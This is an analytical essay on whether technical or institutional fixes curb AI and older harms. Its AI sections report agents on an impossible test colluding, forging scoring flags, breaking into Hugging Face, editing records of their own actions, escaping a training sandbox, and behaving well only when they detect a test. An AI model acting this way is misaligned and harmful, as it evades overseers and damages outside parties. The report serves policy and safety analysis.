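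Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about retraining than the sandbox figures might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it carries some weight because Anthropic has an interest in saying that its training works. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods generalize well but the most obvious one doesn't.

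### The Hugging Face break-in

The fullest account of the July incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they shared a system for installing software. Some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

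Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI had not set up the scoring software to check how flags were obtained, but the agents expected such a check and thought it would stop them from using the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool it, and one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 11 July agents uploaded malicious datasets and began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. About 700 agents took part, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

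AISI describes a similar case on a smaller scale. It had accidentally made one of its hacking tests impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Impossible tasks may therefore be a common trigger. Checking that every task has a solution would take much less work than retraining a model or pausing its development, but it would only prevent incidents during tests, and customers will also give agents impossible tasks.

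METR's investigation was independent only within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate. Someone choosing between retraining and stricter rules would need to know those things. METR also admits that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. That is understandable, but it is a good reason to give investigators a legal right of entry.

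### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

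According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and said it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also said the delays and costs of its new security work were great.

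The pause is some evidence against Krueger's argument that competition makes companies drop expensive precautions. But two weeks is a short time, and Anthropic did not pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI can also change its rule whenever it likes. Its leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, and the company was already rewriting the framework when it announced the pause.

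The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, about a month after that announcement. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), and the company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause did not affect ChatGPT's users. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its systems further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

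Neither kind of fix prevented the September incident. 北京商报 reports that the training run already penalised this sort of behaviour, so the technical fix had not worked reliably. The escape also came after the August pause and the security work that accompanied it. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and begin a new one with more alignment training. The pause gave its staff time to do this, but only the new training could change how the model behaved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops.

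AISI also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them took action against real people. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests, and was resuming most of them by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has no competitors, so its decision suggests that a pause can be a sensible response to an incident and not just good publicity. The pause also means that governments relying on AISI's tests to approve models have to expect interruptions.

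### Safety cases and review steps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

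The September incident shows how a safety case can help and how it can fail. IANS reported that OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, and nobody noticed until the agent got out. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, one incident showed that the argument for continuing no longer held. A general promise to train models carefully would have been much harder to disprove.

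By November OpenAI had added review steps, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release. OpenAI has not shown that an outsider can stop a model at either step. An internal review under OpenAI's own rules is still useful, but it is weakest when the company most wants to release the model.

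### Counting incidents

None of these cases has a comparison group. OpenAI changed its security, its monitoring and its training at about the same time, so a fall in incidents after October would not show which change was responsible. To separate the effects, the company could give the same impossible tasks to the model before and after retraining, with identical security. It could then repeat the test with the new security and the old model.

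The size of the problem also depends heavily on what one counts. If OpenAI started 30,000 agents in July, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. But of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Because the agents were copies of a few models and were encouraging each other, the break-in is statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate failures.

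Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems outside the tests, 北京商报 reports. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, but it doesn't show that Claude is safer than OpenAI's models. The tests were different, and two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so other incidents may have gone unnoticed too. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also tend to look worse than one that doesn't.

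According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. If the logs also recorded how many tasks the agents attempted, researchers could compare incident rates before and after a pause or a new training method.

### Voluntary rules and legal duties

OpenAI's pauses, safety cases and review steps are mostly voluntary, but it has some legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, but they cover internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. This partial coverage matters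 because the July break-in happened during an internal test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Liability is better suited to this incident than to many AI harms. Hugging Face knows whose agents attacked it, and OpenAI can afford to pay, so two of Shavell's main objections to relying on lawsuits don't apply. A ruling against OpenAI could give every developer a reason to secure its tests. But the case has only begun, and companies might disclose less about their incidents in response, since a prosecutor could quote what they disclose.

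Congress has not yet passed a law on the most advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
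- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Approval before release would not by itself have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was internal. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the message board, or at least asked whether the agents were really isolated. OpenAI now says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so he may be unlikely to sign a law that slows development.

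### Release rules and models that recognise tests

Rules that make release depend on good behaviour usually measure that behaviour with tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

Suppose a regulator allows release only if a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tests, and two companies each submit a model. Both models behave well whenever they detect signs of a test.

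| | Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing | Share of tests it suspects | Measured misbehaviour | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 10% | 96% | 0.4% | Release |
| Model B | 2% | 20% | 1.6% | No release |

The regulator approves the model that is five times as dangerous in ordinary use. It has followed its rule correctly, and neither a bigger fine nor more inspectors would have changed the result. The institutional fix depends unusually heavily on the technical one here. When a labelling law relies on a weak watermark, the failure is visible once someone finds an unlabelled fake, but a release rule that relies on a distorted test can certify a dangerous model as safe.

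The rule can also make the distortion worse. A company whose model fails has a strong incentive to retrain it on similar cases until it passes, and Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. An independent tester could prevent some of this by keeping its test cases secret. But a model could still recognise that an unfamiliar case is a test, so testers also need cases that look like real work.

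Another approach is to rely less on tests and release models in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model designed to work for long periods. They saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's training. The limited release, an institutional fix, probably revealed these failures because the staff were giving the model real work.

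Staged release is much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks and staff give it 1,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance they will see nothing wrong. They would need to give it about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A rule could therefore require a minimum number of real tasks at each stage, as well as a minimum time. The staff would also have to notice the failure, which is harder if the model hides it. In July, METR found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale.

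## Long-run results from spam, bank card fraud and car safety

Most AI laws and safeguards are too new for anyone to know how well they will work over a decade. Spam, bank card fraud and car crashes are older problems that both engineers and rule-makers have tried to reduce, and researchers have had years to study the results.

### The CAN-SPAM Act and spam filters

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main US law on junk email. It allowed unsolicited advertising but required senders to identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop writing to anyone who opted out. An ordinary retailer could comply cheaply, but a seller of counterfeit pills had no intention of giving a real address and often sent the messages from other people's infected computers, which made the seller hard to find.

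Seven years after the law was passed, when Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied spam for *Click Trajectories* (2011), it still amounted to tens of billions of messages a day. The law may still have reduced spam, because nobody knows how much there would have been without it, and American authorities did close some spam operations when they had jurisdiction. But the law clearly didn't come close to ending spam, and it probably changed the behaviour of legitimate companies most.

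Filters did more for ordinary readers, since they work whether or not the sender obeys the law. But when defenders began to block the addresses that spam came from, spammers switched to webmail accounts and botnets (networks of infected computers). They could also send more. If a filter improves from stopping 90% of spam to 99%, a spammer can reach as many inboxes as before by sending ten times as many messages. Since sending costs almost nothing, a better filter can protect readers and also increase the total amount of spam sent.

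Defending against spam is expensive. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, reports in *Security Economics* (2012) that one botnet, Rustock, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Rustock's share of that was about $330 million, so defenders spent nearly $100 for every dollar its operators made. Anderson concluded that governments should put more effort into arresting the few gangs responsible. Spam filters have lasted for decades only because companies keep paying people to update them.

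### The banks behind the spam

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, grouped the shops they led to by operator, and bought goods from the main ones to see which banks received the payments.

One spam message advertised Viagra. Its link led to a web address registered in Russia and a site hosted in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank was in Azerbaijan and the pills came from India. Most of these suppliers were easy to replace, but the bank was not.

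| What the seller needs | Available supply | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | About 900 accredited registrars | Minutes, for as little as $1 |
| Hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study | Days or weeks |

The 95% figure assumes that shops with the same operator used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse payments to the few banks involved. They thought the issuers could update a blacklist of these banks faster than the sellers could find new ones.

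Something similar soon happened. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines for banks that broke them. Companies whose products were being counterfeited made test purchases, and the card networks used these to identify the sellers' banks and demand action. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for drugs and software during this campaign. When a network stopped using an account, they recorded what happened to their next purchase:

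| Next purchase | No complaint against the old account (185 accounts) | Complaint against the old account (48 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

These numbers are less dramatic than the study's conclusion that the campaign devastated counterfeit software sales. Most sellers found another bank, and the failure rate hardly rose. For software alone, it was 6 out of 16 after a complaint and 8 out of 44 without one, which suggests an effect, but the sample is small. The stronger evidence comes from the sellers. In November 2011, one software network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. Someone wrote on an underground forum, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for this software), and a week later wrote that all the networks had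 closed.

McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one manufacturer targeted every network and every new account. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and pharmacies had more money to spend on adapting. Persistence was affordable because a test purchase cost tens of dollars, while a seller who lost an account could lose over $1 million. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for up to six months, so a bank could be holding about $1 million from a seller with $20 million in annual sales.

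The surviving sellers fought back in several ways:

- Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
- Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products, since only the owner of a brand could complain about it.
- Many pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false category rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to almost 70% in the study's last two months.

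McCoy and colleagues measured accounts and sales, not how much less spam people received. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against payment accounts also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same pattern in fraud on online platforms, where criminals can easily get more accounts and traffic but not more ways to collect the money.

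The method fails when criminals don't need a bank. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examines spam that threatens to expose the recipient's sexual secrets unless they pay in Bitcoin. Spammers who sold products needed a credible shop, a payment processor and a willing bank, but a blackmailer needs only a Bitcoin address. Bitcoin was much less useful to the software sellers, who had to persuade ordinary customers to use it.

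Both CAN-SPAM and the payment campaign were institutional fixes. CAN-SPAM needed a huge number of senders to cooperate, many of them anonymous and already breaking other laws. The payment campaign needed only a few banks to cooperate, each of which could lose access to Visa. Weinberg liked engineering because it needed few decisions, and here a rule had the same advantage. Payment firms that cut off nudification services use the same method.

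### Who pays for a disputed withdrawal

In the early 1990s, American and British banks had similar cash machines but responded very differently when customers denied making a withdrawal. In the United States, federal rules required the bank to refund the money unless it could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks usually said their systems could not be wrong, so the customer must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a relative.

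*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers feared that the American rule would bring a huge number of them. If that average held for all of the roughly 10,000 American banks in the card networks, the total would be about $150 million a year, but each bank could easily bear its share.

The British rule made it easier for banks to overlook their own failures. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and used it to make 43 withdrawals of £200. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and it found the thief only because he confessed. Another bank required two employees to handle new cards and PINs together until a manager ended the practice to save money, and losses rose tenfold. Anderson found that most fraud came from mistakes and bad management like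 this, while equipment makers had been preparing for attackers with the skills of an intelligence agency.

Banks that dismissed complaints also had no reliable count of errors. In 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two cash machine transactions a day, out of three million. During a lawsuit that year, the estimated error rate rose in stages to one in 34,000, more than 40 times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed that it was one in 10,000.

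Anderson reported in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) that British banks spent more than American banks on devices that keep PINs secret from a bank's own staff, even though American banks bore more of the fraud losses. British banks used the devices, while most American banks made do with ordinary software. The devices could not stop a clerk from issuing an extra card, and Anderson concluded that British banks mainly wanted them as evidence that they had been careful.

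Anderson later wrote that this pattern had puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that it was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. *Information Security Economics* reports that British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, but says only that this "may have been" moral hazard.

The caution is justified because Anderson's early work drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and court cases, and he was advising customers who were suing the banks. These sources are good evidence of how fraud happened but weak evidence of how much fraud each country had. The devices were also only one kind of security spending. Banks in New York and Los Angeles, for example, used cameras to settle disputes.

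Even so, the American rule had a clear advantage because it put the loss on the bank, the only party that could repair the system. Regulators didn't have to choose between cameras and encryption, since each bank had a reason to find out which worked. Shavell's conditions for relying on liability also held, because customers knew which bank to blame and the bank could pay. A student accused of submitting AI-written work can be in the British bank customer's position if the university treats the detector as infallible and the student has to prove it wrong.

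### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

Banks later replaced the easily copied magnetic strip with a chip that is much harder to clone. By October 2005 chip cards with PINs were in widespread use in Britain, and ADTmag's *Phantom Withdrawals* (2005) described the risk of unexplained withdrawals as "much reduced". The article gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how much the risk fell.

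An earlier case in Norway shows why the liability rule was still needed after the chip, because the better technology had made banks there more confident in blaming customers. In the early 1990s, after Norwegian banks had issued chip cards to all their customers, someone stole cards from offices at the University of Trondheim and used them in the town. The limits on one card should have stopped the thief at 11,000 kroner, but he got 18,000. As Anderson recounts, the banks refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and still insisted that nobody could have used the card without the customer's PIN.

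A chip protects a card only when a machine reads it. Online shops ask for the number printed on the card, so a thief who has stolen that number doesn't need the chip. As chip cards spread, first in Britain and later in the United States, criminals shifted from copying cards towards using stolen numbers online and over the phone. The chip displaced fraud to another kind of transaction, even though the customer's bank and card stayed the same.

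Online fraud grew partly because online shopping was growing, so not all of the increase was displacement. Suppose fraud with copied cards falls by £100 million after chips arrive, while online fraud rises from £50 million to £130 million. If online shopping doubled over the same period, online fraud would probably have reached £100 million anyway. Only about £30 million of the increase would then be displacement, and the chips would have prevented about £70 million of fraud. Someone who compared only the totals would think the chips had prevented £20 million.

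Card networks used liability to spread chip technology. From October 2015, for example, an American shop that couldn't read chips generally bore the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Shops could decide whether a new terminal was worth the price. The liability rule determined how quickly shops adopted the chip, but not which kind of fraud the chip made harder.

### Seat belts with and without a law

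Nobody profits from defeating a seat belt, but many drivers once didn't bother to wear one. In December 1984, New York adopted the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts, and nearly every other state followed by 1997. Cars already had the belts, but average use was only 30% where no law applied.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied belt use and traffic deaths in every US state from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts look harmful. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav looked at the changes in belt use that followed the laws, which states adopted in different years.

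Primary enforcement laws let police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt, while secondary enforcement laws let them fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019.

| | Increase in belt use, 1983–1997 | Fall in deaths of people in cars, 1983–2019 |
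| --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary enforcement | 11 percentage points | Smaller, and dependent on the statistical method |
| Primary enforcement | 22 percentage points | 5% to 9% |

Police powers therefore doubled the law's effect on belt use, although both kinds of law required drivers to do the same thing. Becker's theory predicts this, since a driver who breaks no other rule runs almost no risk of a fine under secondary enforcement. The benefit of primary enforcement also lasted, with deaths about 5% lower in the year a law took effect and about 8% lower four or more years later.

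The gain was smaller than officials had hoped. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected to save 5,536. Laboratory evidence suggested that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises use from 30% to 52%, deaths should fall by

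0.45 × (0.52 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.30) ≈ 11%

The measured fall was 5% to 9%. One likely reason is that cautious people are more willing to obey the law, while those most likely to crash still don't wear seat belts. Tests of AI safeguards could overestimate their benefit for the same reason if the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to use the protected product.

### Peltzman's argument

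The economist Sam Peltzman proposed another reason in 1975. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, so seat belts could save drivers but lead to more pedestrian deaths. In the extreme version, associated with the psychologist Gerald Wilde, people accept a fixed level of risk and drive faster until they reach it again.

Researchers can test this by counting the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a car's belt can't protect. If belts make drivers careless, these deaths should increase. Early studies disagreed, and some found the increase Peltzman predicted. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of those results, then showed that the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for people buckling up in response to danger.

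Anderson and colleagues mostly found no effect on deaths among people outside cars either. But when they gave more weight to populous states, for example, three of four calculations linked the change from secondary to primary enforcement with more of these deaths. Some drivers may therefore respond as Peltzman thought.

This response would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people in cars and 5,000 people outside them died each year. A 5% fall in deaths among people in cars would save 1,750 lives a year, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to offset it. The 5% already allows for any extra crashes that careless driving causes among people in cars. Neither study suggests an increase that large in deaths outside cars.

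Peltzman's question is still worth asking about AI. A company might give an AI agent more access because its safeguards have improved, much as Krueger fears in his "ditch of danger". Researchers should check for this the way the belt studies did, by measuring both how well the safeguard protects the user and how much harm comes to people it doesn't protect.

Seat belts needed both a technical and an institutional fix. Belts protected the people who wore them, and an enforceable rule got many others to wear them. A belt also satisfies Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for a good technological fix, because it acts directly on the cause of death and the deaths are easy to count. Unlike spam filters, belts haven't needed constant updates to stay useful, which fits the prediction that technical fixes last longest when nobody is trying to defeat them.

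### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI changes much faster than cars do. Cohen and Einav could use 15 years of data because a seat belt in 1997 did the same job as one in 1983. A 15-year study of refusal training would mostly describe models that almost nobody still used. Findings about incentives may last longer, because whoever bears the loss from a faulty system has a reason to fix it, whether the system reads bank cards or writes software.

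Displacement is also faster with chatbots. A spam seller who lost a bank needed days or weeks to find another, which gave investigators time to identify the new account. A person refused by one chatbot can try another within a minute. A campaign like the software manufacturer's would have to cover nearly all the useful models from the start, because users would switch models faster than it could respond.

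People can also copy software. The payment campaign worked because every new account needed a bank's approval, but nobody has to approve another copy of an open-weight model. Cutting off payments can still hurt a business that sells access to such a model, but it won't stop a teenager who runs one at home to make pictures of a classmate and isn't paying anyone. Advanced chips and synthetic DNA are the closest things in AI to the spammers' banks, because someone has to make and deliver them.

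The hardest difference to overcome is that some of the worst possible AI harms are too rare for counts to show whether a fix worked. With 35,000 road deaths a year, random variation alone would usually change the total by about 190, so a fall of 1,750 stands out. Other things also affect road deaths, so the researchers compared states, and there were enough deaths to make that comparison.

Suppose instead that AI would cause a catastrophe once every 20 years on average, and that a new law halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 61% without the law and 78% with it. A government could therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about whether the law worked. It also couldn't conclude from one catastrophe in that decade that the law had failed.

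This problem doesn't affect every AI risk. Scams, sexual deepfakes and wrongful accusations of cheating are common enough to measure, and American states are adopting AI laws at different times, as they did with seat belt laws. If states recorded these harms the same way before and after each law, researchers could use methods much like Cohen and Einav's.

For rare disasters, the best substitute for long-run results is probably a count of near misses. Anderson complained in 1993 that banks hid their failures, whereas investigators published what they learned from every plane crash so that the whole aviation industry could improve. The incident logs that METR wants AI companies to keep could provide counts of near misses, but these counts would be useful only if the small failures had the same causes as the large ones. A developer might eliminate nine-tenths of its recorded escapes by fixing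 careless network settings and still be no safer from a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.
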